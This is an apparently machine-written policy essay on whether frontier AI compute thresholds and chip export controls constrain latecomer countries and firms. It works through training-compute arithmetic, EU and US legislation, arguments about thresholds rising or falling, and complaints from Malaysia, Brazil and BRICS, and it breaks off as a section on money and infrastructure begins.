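# Do frontier-only compute thresholds constrain late-developing countries and firms?

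## Training compute, thresholds and access controls

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a law treats an AI model, or the company that trains it, differently. Governments in the United States and the European Union began writing such thresholds into their rules in 2023. They wanted to single out the most capable general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task, like the models behind ChatGPT) without listing in advance what those models would be able to do. They set the thresholds high so that only the few companies that could afford such large training runs would have to test their models and report on them.

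Rules written for the frontier target the most capable current models and the few companies that train them. People disagree about whether these rules also hold back latecomers, the countries and firms that do not yet train such models. Defenders of compute thresholds say latecomers are unaffected because they work far below the thresholds. Critics answer that regulators will lower the thresholds as training becomes more efficient, and that controls on chips, cloud rental and models already restrict everyone below them. A third group thinks that money and infrastructure limit latecomers far more than thresholds or access controls do. All three positions depend on claims about quantities, so the arithmetic comes first.

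### Counting the computation in a training run

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, as it processes data. Nearly all of this is addition and multiplication. A single addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP in the training run.

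A chip's speed, measured in FLOP per second, is different from training compute, which is the total number of operations used to train a model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP per second the car's speed. The two are easy to mix up. For example, KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024), an Associated Press report, gives the American threshold as a number of operations per second, but the threshold is a total.

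There are two usual ways to estimate the total, and the European Commission (2025) describes both in its guidelines for companies that have to do the sum. One starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments into which developers split their text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Passing the token forward through the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, and only the parameters in that part count as "active". In an ordinary dense model, every parameter is active.

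The Commission's worked examples include a dense model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another model has only 600 million parameters but takes more compute, 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it is trained on 36 trillion tokens. Model size is therefore a poor guide to training compute without the amount of training data. A dense model with 100 billion parameters would need nearly 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

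The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it delivers in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, has a peak speed of 989 trillion (about 10^15) FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation over 90 days (7.78 million seconds), one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in that time therefore takes roughly 3,250 chips, and 10^26 takes ten times as many. The table adds the rental cost at $2 per chip-hour, the bulk price that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, assumed in early 2024.

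| Training run | H100s needed for 90 days | Chip-hours | Rent at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | about 33 | 70,000 | $140,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 325 | 700,000 | $1.4 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | 7 million | $14 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | 70 million | $140 million |

These figures depend on assumptions about utilisation, numerical precision and failed runs. At 50% utilisation, which the Commission uses in its examples, 2,600 chips would be enough to reach 10^25. Training on 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the H100's speed, and the guidelines count every operation equally whatever its precision, so a developer training at 8 bits could reach the threshold with about half the chips. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark assumed 8-bit training and added 50% for bugs and failed runs, which gave $10.4 million for 10^25 and $104 million for 10^26. Adding 50% to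 the 16-bit figures in the table gives $21 million and $210 million. None of these figures includes salaries or earlier experiments.

The H100 is no longer Nvidia's best chip, but *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 ran mainly on H100s and closely related chips. It also counts 150,000 H100s in the Colossus cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI as of June 2025. On the assumptions above, those chips alone would perform 10^25 FLOP in two days and 10^26 in about twenty.

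Which compute counts toward a threshold is partly a legal choice. Under the EU's AI Act the count is cumulative, and estimates need only be accurate to within 30%. It includes the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the generation of private synthetic data, including discarded samples. It excludes failed experiments, safety testing and, in distillation, where a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, the compute used to train the existing model. This last exclusion is relevant to latecomers, who have the most to gain from learning from someone else's stronger model.

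In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued for a narrower count that includes only the main training run. They noted that fine-tuning usually added around 1% more compute at the time, and that developers fine-tune so often that re-measuring each time would be a heavy burden.

### Why regulators count compute

Regulators cannot directly measure the danger of a model that does not exist yet, but they can get an estimate of its training compute early. Developers plan large runs in detail because the chips cost so much, so they know the approximate total before they start. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed using this estimate to require notification when a developer commits resources to the main run. Outsiders can also check the figure, since cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour,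 and a count of chip-hours reveals nothing about a model's design or data.

The other half of the case is that compute goes along with capability. Researchers have found regularities known as scaling laws: as training compute rises, together with the amount of data and the number of parameters, a model's prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve. Practical abilities tend to follow, though less smoothly. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, small versions scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and the ability then appeared rather suddenly at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Such jumps are an argument for looking hard at any unusually large run, whatever its developer expects of it. (Some researchers think the jumps are partly an artefact of tests that give no credit for near misses.)

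Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute is an indirect measure of risk. Compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is tight. They conclude that a threshold should serve as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Tests of those models' capabilities should then determine which precautions they need. This filter can miss dangerous systems. Drug researchers once used MegaSyn, a modest molecule-design program, to look for toxic compounds, and within six hours it had produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents. Techniques applied after training can also improve a model as much as a fivefold or even twentyfold increase in compute would.

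Sara Hooker, who led the research division of the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that there was no clear scientific support for using compute as a proxy for risk. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety laws, replied in the same news report that compute was generally agreed to be about the best measure available. His reply looks stronger when compute is compared with capability tests. These tests come only after the developer has spent the money, they follow no common standard, and a developer can train a model to do well or badly on them. By contrast, a developer who cuts compute while using the same methods gets a weaker model.

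Compute thresholds also sort developers by wealth, which matters directly to latecomers. With the same chips and methods, a training run ten times larger costs about ten times as much. Heim and Koessler count this sorting as an advantage because it keeps the burden away from start-ups and universities.

### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

The United States set its threshold first, on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order introduced reporting duties for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It was aimed at the next generation of models, as the main threshold was higher than the training compute of any model then in existence and roughly five times the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model that reached it. The threshold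 was provisional, and the order directed the Secretary of Commerce to update it regularly. California's legislature reused 10^26 in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, and added a condition that the compute cost more than $100 million, but the governor vetoed the bill. President Trump revoked the executive order on returning to office in January 2025.

In December 2023, EU negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act, including a training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Models above it are presumed to pose "systemic risk" and face extra duties. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the aim was to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were then developing. The EU set its threshold at the frontier, whereas the US had set its own just above it. GPT-4 exceeded the EU threshold, as did Google's Gemini Ultra by outside estimates.

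Observers looking at the same few models disagreed about whether this threshold was too high or too low. The day after the deal, the legal scholar Hacker (2023) objected in *Statement AI Act Trilogue* that it was too high because, to his knowledge, only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. A few months later, Clark predicted that it would catch far more companies than its drafters expected, because many had already spent over $10 million on a single training run. He guessed that the French firm Mistral was among them.

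Both numbers mainly reflect where the frontier stood in 2023, not a measured point at which models become dangerous. Heim and Koessler describe the uncertainty about risk at any given level of compute as high. The frontier has since moved. The compute used in notable training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and at that pace the largest runs grow tenfold in about 20 months.

### Duties and access controls

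The AI Act's threshold is an example of a rule that imposes duties on developers because of something they do, in this case training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. These developers must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and take certain precautions. Developers who stay under the threshold have none of these duties unless the Commission designates their model individually.

An access control works on what a developer can get hold of in the first place. It limits who may buy chips, rent them over a network or use a finished model, whatever the size of the run they have in mind. Governments impose some of these limits and companies impose others. The standard example is the American licence requirement for exports of advanced chips, which depends on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence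 Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the definition:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. Each step counts as two operations, so the first two factors multiply to give the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second. The bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. For the H100, TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Nvidia's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, but that figure assumes a shortcut for data full of zeros, which TPP excludes. Switching to 8-bit numbers doubles the speed and halves the bit length, so TPP stays the same. Training compute differs because lower precision lets the same chip reach a larger total.

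The control covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more that also have high enough performance per square millimetre. An H100's TPP is more than three times the first threshold and nearly ten times the second.

Suppose a university laboratory wants to buy one server with eight H100s. On the earlier assumptions, the server could perform about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP in 90 days, roughly one four-hundredth of the EU threshold and far below the level that would trigger any compute-based duty. But each chip exceeds the export-control limit, so if the laboratory is in a country to which the licence requirement applies, the seller needs a US licence to ship the server. A developer can avoid a threshold duty by training a smaller model with less compute, but this would not remove the licence requirement, which applies to the chip itself.

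### Drift and ratchet

A threshold that spares latecomers today could still reach them later in two ways. The first is drift, in which the threshold stays fixed while more developers cross it as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $14 million run in the table would cost about $7 million after two years and under $3 million after five. As a rough illustration, only two models had exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but more than 200 had by the mid-2020s. A law that set its threshold at that level in 2017 would have come to cover all of them without being amended. Cheaper chips explain only part of that increase, because developers also spent much more.

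In a ratchet, by contrast, the regulator repeatedly lowers the threshold. Suppose better training methods let a 10^24 FLOP run produce a model as capable as one that used to take 10^25, and the Commission cuts the EU threshold to 10^24 to keep such models covered. A developer planning a run of 3 × 10^24 would then come under the rule without changing its budget or plans, and the next improvement in methods could lead to another cut.

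The AI Act lets the Commission lower or raise the compute threshold in light of technological developments, including algorithmic improvements. Heim and Koessler point out that progress in training methods is a reason to lower the threshold, because it makes smaller runs more capable, and also a reason to raise it, because developers with fewer resources come within reach of it.

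## The view that frontier-only rules leave latecomers free

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly expect regulators to raise them over time, or at least to keep them near the frontier. They have usually had start-ups and universities in mind, and latecomer countries hardly come up. Their reasoning carries over to countries easily enough, because a threshold depends only on the number of operations. A national laboratory planning a run of 10^23 FLOP is as far below the EU's 10^25 as a start-up planning the same run. Written out as premises, the argument is:

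1. Few developers reach the threshold. (Empirical for the present, a prediction for any later year.)
2. The heavy duties apply only to those developers. (Legal.)
3. The duties are to test and disclose, and they prohibit nobody from training or releasing a model. (Legal.)
4. Regulators can raise the threshold as the frontier moves. (The power is legal. That they will use it is a prediction.)
5. A latecomer therefore loses nothing that it could do now. (The conclusion.)

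For a latecomer that stays small, the conclusion follows almost directly, since the duties do not apply to it. For one that hopes to grow, the conclusion also depends on what the duties require and which way the threshold moves. If it crossed the threshold, it would have to run tests and file reports, but it could still sell its model. The threshold might also rise before the latecomer reaches it. The argument covers only rules that impose duties above a threshold, so it does not show that a laboratory is free if it cannot get a licence to import chips.

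### Who has to comply

Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047, told a town hall in 2024, "We're not looking to cover startups." According to *Wiener*, an account of the event in the AI policy publication Transformer, he also announced the bill's $100 million cost condition there to stress that he was targeting only the very largest models. He made the same case in September 2025 for SB 53, the successor bill that became law. According to the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), he said that training at 10^26 operations is so expensive that only a limited number of labs do it, and that "we don't want to place the same obligations on startups" as on Google, Meta or OpenAI.

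Members of Congress described the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, in a similar way. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin said the bill was aimed at a "handful of companies" and left start-ups alone because it tied coverage to large spending on AI research and development.

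Several of the American bills have a financial threshold as well as, or instead of, a compute threshold. This supports their sponsors' claims that the bills are narrow, which sponsors have an obvious interest in making. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the committee added a revenue threshold to SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The threshold was $100 million at that stage and $500 million by the September hearing. The New York State Senate says its RAISE Act applies only to companies that have spent over $100 million on computing to train advanced models.

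A cost test also counteracts the drift caused by falling compute prices. A 10^26 FLOP run costs about $140 million, so any run that met SB 1047's compute condition would also have met its $100 million cost condition. But with prices halving every 2.1 years, the same run would cost less than $100 million after about a year, and the cost condition would then determine which runs the law covered. After five years, $100 million would buy about 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP, so a start-up could train well past 10^26 FLOP without coming under the law, even if the law had never been amended.

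A threshold in compute alone has no such protection, so the claim that few developers reach it is a prediction when applied to the next few years. The technology investor David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill on this ground in October 2026. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he argued that its threshold of 10^25 would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He objected to the level of the threshold and its future reach but did not reject frontier-only rules, writing that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies.

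These laws exempt small developers only from the duties written for the frontier. Wiener told the committee that a company above the 10^26 compute threshold but below the revenue test would still have to disclose basic safety details, and that SB 53's whistleblower protections reach smaller models too. The EU's AI Act requires documentation and a copyright policy from developers of general-purpose models at any level of compute. Heim and Koessler think most AI rules should not depend on training compute, because bias in hiring depends on how an employer uses a model, and a small model can infringe copyright as easily as a large one.

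### What the duties require

"Testing and disclosure" fairly describes the American state laws. Under SB 53, the largest developers must publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release on the bill, adds that it creates no new liability for harm done by AI systems. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

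Heim and Koessler argue that because the threshold is a first filter and a crude measure of risk, it should trigger only inexpensive requirements that a regulator can later withdraw. They accept a few precautions at the threshold itself, such as tighter security around a model's parameters, provided the developer can drop them once the model proves safe.

The AI Act has a provision of this kind, which lets a developer above 10^25 try to show the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk. This could help latecomers most. The Act defines the capabilities that matter as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a developer that first reaches 10^25 several years after the leaders will probably have built a much less capable model. But it would still have to assemble the evidence and persuade the Commission.

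Besides testing and disclosure, the Act also requires developers above the threshold to reduce the risks they find and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Heim and Koessler concede that this may appear to go beyond what compute alone can justify. They want the codes of practice, which spell out the Act's duties, to make the required precautions depend on test results.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a response to the California governor's veto of SB 1047, likewise proposes that the government restrict a model only if tests find dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons. Defenders of thresholds have therefore always allowed for prohibition, but they object to prohibiting a model merely because its training run was large.

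Legislators have since begun to write restrictions into bills. In 2024 Wiener rejected proposals to require a licence for large training runs, saying he did not want the government deciding which models companies could train. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, went further than SB 53. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the state assembly, writes in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that it barred developers from releasing models that their own tests found would unreasonably risk catastrophic harm. By December 2026 Congress had three serious frontier bills before it, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would let the government block dangerous models. They say one of the bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach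 by requiring developers to get approval before releasing any advanced model.

None of this affects a developer far below the frontier. A latecomer that hopes to reach the frontier has more reason to care, because it can always file a report but might not get an approval. The premise holds for the state laws already in force but looks weaker for federal law.

### What would replace thresholds

Much of the appeal of this view comes from comparing thresholds with the alternatives. Critics of thresholds often say that regulators should look at what a model can do rather than its training compute. Transformer replies that this would require expensive, slow tests on every new model to find the few dangerous ones, including thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no such risk. Many start-ups could not bear the cost. With a threshold, testing is "only forced on those who can afford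 it". *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* makes the same point about in-depth testing and audits, which could constrain small organisations and academics. Counting a model's users would be cheaper, but it can only be done after release.

This is a good argument against testing everyone. It gives weaker support to the claim about latecomers, because they would be just as free with no frontier rules at all. Thresholds benefit latecomers only if the realistic alternative is a law that covers all developers.

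### Whether thresholds will rise

Heim and Koessler expect a threshold set out of caution to rise over time. Regulators cover large models today because those models might be dangerous, and as they learn more they should be able to stop regulating the ones that turn out to be harmless. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that a regulator could abolish a threshold once protective measures are good enough. Transformer describes a possible routine in which the regulator sets the threshold between the current generation of models and the next, developers test the new models, and the regulator raises the threshold again if they find nothing dangerous. Leading models tend to arrive in waves with similar compute, so one adjustment per wave might be enough.

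Regulators also have a selfish reason to avoid low thresholds, since every extra developer means another set of reports to check.

The wording of the AI Act also supports this view. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so Heim and Koessler read it as covering a group that changes as the frontier advances. On that reading, the Commission would have to raise the 10^25 threshold to keep up. They also mention a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Since the largest runs grow tenfold in about 20 months, a developer whose compute stayed further behind the frontier than about 20 months would never come under such a rule. Neither the EU nor the United States chose this design.

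The same works also give reasons to set thresholds lower. Techniques applied after training keep improving, so Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could build in a safety margin of roughly a factor of ten. They also say that a threshold below the frontier could be warranted if society adapts too slowly to what the models can do. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that open-source models may need a lower threshold for some duties, since other people can train them further and the developer cannot recall them. That lower threshold would apply to any latecomer that releases its models for download. The Transformer article assumes a slowly rising threshold but takes no position on whether thresholds should go up or down in the long run. The premise that thresholds will rise is the least secure, because although the law permits regulators to raise a threshold, even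 the strongest supporters of thresholds have not settled whether they should.

### The claim that latecomers gain

A stronger version of the view holds that latecomers benefit, because leaders pay for safety work and everyone shares the results. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* contains the core of this argument. As training methods improve, many developers will be able to reach abilities that only a few can reach today. If the first developers to reach them work responsibly, others gain time to understand the dangers, settle on safe practices and prepare defences before the abilities spread.

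The article cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute would match today's frontier in about 30 months, and could use tests and safety methods that others had already developed. Faster progress would bring the latecomer to that point sooner but leave less time to prepare.

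As a second reason, Wiener told the committee that if nobody acts and "something goes badly awry", the reaction could squelch innovation. A latecomer would suffer from such a backlash without having caused the accident. The benefit to latecomers of preventing one is hard to estimate because it depends on how likely the accident is and how much the duties on leaders reduce that likelihood.

How much latecomers can learn from leaders depends on what the leaders have to publish. According to Wiener's press release, developers covered by the AI Act disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency, while SB 53 requires public disclosure in less detail. A small developer abroad can therefore read a Californian safety protocol but not a confidential European one. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, welcomed SB 53 in the same release because it would give everyone evidence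 for policy decisions about AI. But companies may redact trade secrets, and they submit risk assessments of models they use only internally to the state in confidence. Latecomers may learn from the public part what the leaders worry about, but not how to build the safeguards.

SB 53's more tangible offer to smaller developers is CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for start-ups and researchers. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsoring groups, told the committee that Stanford had about 300 of the specialised chips needed to develop large models, while Microsoft had 1.8 million. A cluster would help with that gap, but it is a subsidy separate from the bill's threshold, and a legislature could enact either one alone.

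Latecomers might also gain a competitive advantage that defenders are less keen to mention. Bores justifies the RAISE Act with a story about two companies. One spends six months on safety testing, the other spends three and launches first, and the careful one loses customers and cuts its own testing the next time. His bill would stop this among the companies it covers, but a firm just below the threshold could still test less and launch before rivals that must test. That advantage gives the leading companies a commercial reason to ask for a lower threshold.

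## The view that thresholds will fall and access controls already bind

Critics of frontier-only rules doubt that latecomers will remain unconstrained, for two reasons. First, as developers learn to reach dangerous capabilities with less compute, a rule aimed at those capabilities has to lower its threshold, so the exemption ends at about the time latecomers reach them. Second, a government that wants to know who is training above a threshold has to control chips and cloud services, and those controls affect every buyer. Some governments and open-source advocates also object that it is unfair to leave latecomers free only below the frontier, because this amounts to banning them from catching up.

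### Why a threshold might follow capability down

Some of the clearest statements of the falling-threshold argument come from work on how to restrain AI. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, says that if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models with less compute than the threshold, regulators must lower it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly concludes that inspections would have to cover a growing amount of compute or a large amount from the start. A critic needs to add only that lowering the threshold brings in developers with less compute.

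Pressure to lower thresholds comes from gains in algorithmic efficiency, which reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute required falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the EU cut its 10^25 FLOP threshold to a third of its value every year to keep covering the same capability, a 90-day training run on a university's eight-chip server, which can perform 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP in that time, would reach the threshold in about five and a half years. A national laboratory that started at 10^23 FLOP and raised its compute fourfold a year, the recent pace of notable training runs, would reach the falling threshold in under two years, at about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the threshold stayed at 10^25, the laboratory would take more than three years to reach it.

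*Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a US agency to approve frontier models before release, describes the same trend in dollars. In 2024, it cost over $150 million to train a model with the capabilities that 10^26 FLOP then implied. The paper projects that cheaper chips and better algorithms will together cut the cost of reaching those capabilities to $1 million by 2028. If the threshold tracked capability, a start-up with $1 million to spend would then need approval. The paper treats the growing number of firms mainly as a workload problem for the agency, and suggests several tiers, with closer scrutiny at higher levels of compute.

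A law can also cover more models without lowering its compute threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists ways to get a capable model from a modest training run. Developers can distil a stronger model, fine-tune an existing one, or let a finished model do more computation for each answer. The paper quotes Sara Hooker's conclusion that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her criticism could lead a regulator to abandon thresholds, but their defenders would rather amend them. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes keeping the 10^26 threshold and also covering models that start below it if the developer then fine-tunes them with more than 15% of the original training compute. The paper estimates that such fine-tuning would cost over $15 million, so this change would hardly affect small developers.

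The argument that thresholds will fall holds only if regulators target a fixed level of capability. If they target whichever models are most advanced, as Heim and Koessler interpret the AI Act, they have reason to raise the threshold instead. The capability must also stay dangerous, since better defences could make it safe to leave small developers alone. And regulators must keep lowering the threshold even as enforcement gets harder. *The Closing Window* says that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if progress continued, for example once a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Even if a threshold that low legally covered every laboratory, regulators might be able to enforce it against almost none of them.

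Even if all this holds, a falling threshold would constrain latecomers less than it appears to. A laboratory that can build a model just short of the dangerous level today could still build one in five years, for much less money. But it could not go beyond that level without taking on the duties, and by then the leaders would be well past it. The loss therefore falls mainly on countries and firms that want to catch up.

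### Why enforcement might reach every buyer

A law that relies on developers to report themselves works only on those who comply. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who do not speak for the UN, notes that rules in the EU, the United States and China depend on self-reporting, and says that outside verification is still necessary. The brief focuses on compute because it is "excludable". A government can withhold chips because they are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. Under one scheme the brief describes, developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and compute providers would check for that notification before granting access to large amounts of compute.

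The board wants to spare smaller organisations, so the scheme would apply only to large training runs "at the outset". A critic could read that phrase as leaving room for the threshold to fall later. The brief also says that the scheme could restrict compute to certified developers "from participating jurisdictions". A laboratory's access would then depend on whether its government had joined as well as on the size of its run.

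Customer checks also have to apply more widely than the duties they enforce. A developer could split a large run among several accounts, so a cloud company has to know who its smaller customers are to catch this. Developers can also rent compute in another country, as the board acknowledges, which gives governments a reason to extend their controls abroad.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, took this reasoning much further in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). The paper responded to a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and possibly licences to develop them. Howard argued that every chip maker would have to build surveillance into its products, since developers would otherwise buy from the one that did not. The surveillance would have to cover home computers too, because people can link gaming computers over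 the internet to train a model together. He quoted Yo Shavit, who had studied chip-level monitoring and thought that exhaustive enforcement would require "surveilling and policing individual citizens' use of their personal computers", which Shavit considered unacceptable.

Howard's conclusion depends on near-exhaustive enforcement. Enforcement of a 10^25 FLOP threshold could be much looser. A run of that size takes thousands of chips, so inspectors could watch only large data centres. If the threshold fell to what a dozen chips can do, his scenario would become far more realistic. Howard also thinks limits on training compute are impossible to enforce, which seems hard to reconcile with the fear that they will shut people out. He answers that they would shut out the wrong people, because organisations rich enough to train a model, or unscrupulous enough to steal one, would have it anyway.

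Governments have complained about controls that already exist. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarises a US rule of November 2026 that requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that his officials were struggling to enforce the American rules because they lacked proper records of who was buying the chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that Malaysia has asked Washington for the names. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) adds that Malaysia has 117 approved data-centre projects to notify once Washington clarifies its requirements.

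Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, raised concerns about the restrictions but was also bargaining over a related American condition, that US companies making chips in Malaysia export them only to the United States. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he accepted the condition for American firms but refused it for Chinese and other foreign ones. He said he did not expect trouble "because we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries.

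Queiroz (2026) warned in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* that the licence requirement could affect the Brazilian federal government's purchase of a supercomputer. The rule lets the US government approve or refuse sales by its own security criteria, though he noted that it is not a general embargo.

Such a rule can harm a buyer even if every licence is granted. In *Compute and Its Discontents*, Shruti Mittal, an analyst at the think tank Carnegie India, argues that countries without their own computing capacity risk depending permanently on outside providers, which leaves them exposed to outages or "sudden restrictions". Mittal offers this as a reason to build local capacity, but a country that builds its own data centre with imported chips still depends on the government that licenses the chips.

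This evidence supports a modest version of the enforcement argument, in which access controls restrict developers who are nowhere near a threshold. That version holds if the controls change what those developers can buy, how soon they get it or what they pay. A stronger version holds that thresholds lead to the controls, and the complaints from Malaysia and Brazil do not support it. The United States imposed the licences because it feared that chips would end up in China, and it would have had the same fear if no law had included a 10^25 threshold. For the stronger version to be true, governments would have to find self-reporting inadequate and turn to chip sellers and cloud companies to make up for it. If only the modest version is true, abolishing every threshold would leave latecomers as constrained as before.

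Either the enforcement argument or the falling-threshold argument can hold if the other fails. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^27, the American licence requirement for chips would not change. A regulator could also keep lowering a threshold while enforcing it only through self-reporting and fines.

### The claim that latecomers may not catch up

Defenders' promise that thresholds take away nothing a latecomer can do now is little comfort to a government that hopes to have its own frontier developers one day. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, China and India, issued a *Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* declaring that all countries have the right to "benefit from, develop, and use AI". They called for access to critical components and said that technical standards must not become barriers to entry for smaller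 companies and developing economies. They also warned that artificial general intelligence controlled by a few actors could create new forms of technological dependence. The statement does not mention compute thresholds. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) quotes similar language from a summit in New Delhi, where governments backed affordable access to AI resources so that all countries could "develop, adopt and deploy" the technology.

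Both texts mention developing AI as well as using it. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in Pakistan's Express Tribune, describes the Global South's choice as one between owning AI and merely renting it. Carnegie India (2026) introduces a collection of essays with a similar contrast between those who shape AI systems and those who are expected to adopt them, and lists the concentration of compute among the causes. China, the main target of American chip controls, has provided a forum for such complaints. Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, reports that delegates at a Shanghai conference in July 2026 warned that advanced computing could become concentrated in rich economies.

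Howard explains how a rule on frontier models could hold latecomers back. Under a licensing system, a new entrant would need permission to build a model as good as the best existing one, although the incumbents needed none to build theirs. Developers with full access to a strong model can use it to build the next one faster, so a latecomer that waits a year for a licence may end up more than a year behind.

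This claim does not require thresholds to fall. If a threshold were always set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, a latecomer would come under the rule just as it began to compete with the leaders.

Whether a threshold amounts to a "ban" depends on what the rules require above it. Howard was attacking licences, and he supports some disclosure requirements. Under a law like SB 53, a latecomer that reaches the frontier takes on the same disclosure duties as its rivals and can keep training. A requirement to get approval before release could become a ban if the regulator refused or took too long. A treaty that capped training runs would ban everyone from exceeding the cap, though the leaders would keep the models they already had.

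The claim also assumes that latecomers would otherwise reach the frontier and that they would gain something there that they cannot get from other people's models. The Irish Times' *AI might kill us all but we want it* (2026) describes a hope among developing countries that AI will let them skip entire stages of technological development. A rented model could make much of that possible, as long as its owner keeps renting it out.

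Some who make the complaint would accept limits on the frontier that also applied to the leaders. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan backed calls at the UN in September 2026 to pace frontier AI, but warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Howard does not want a slowdown, but he would hold its advocates to a similar standard. In June 2026 posts reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026), Howard accused Anthropic of using its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. He wrote that a company that calls for a slowdown and has the best model should make sure its own organisation cannot use that model.

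## The view that money and infrastructure are the real limits

Even if no AI law restrains it, a latecomer still has to buy chips, power them and hire people who know how to use them. On this view, most countries would stay far behind the frontier even if governments repealed every compute threshold and access control. Much of the evidence comes from development economists who were not studying thresholds, so the conclusion that AI rules hardly matter is inferred from their figures.

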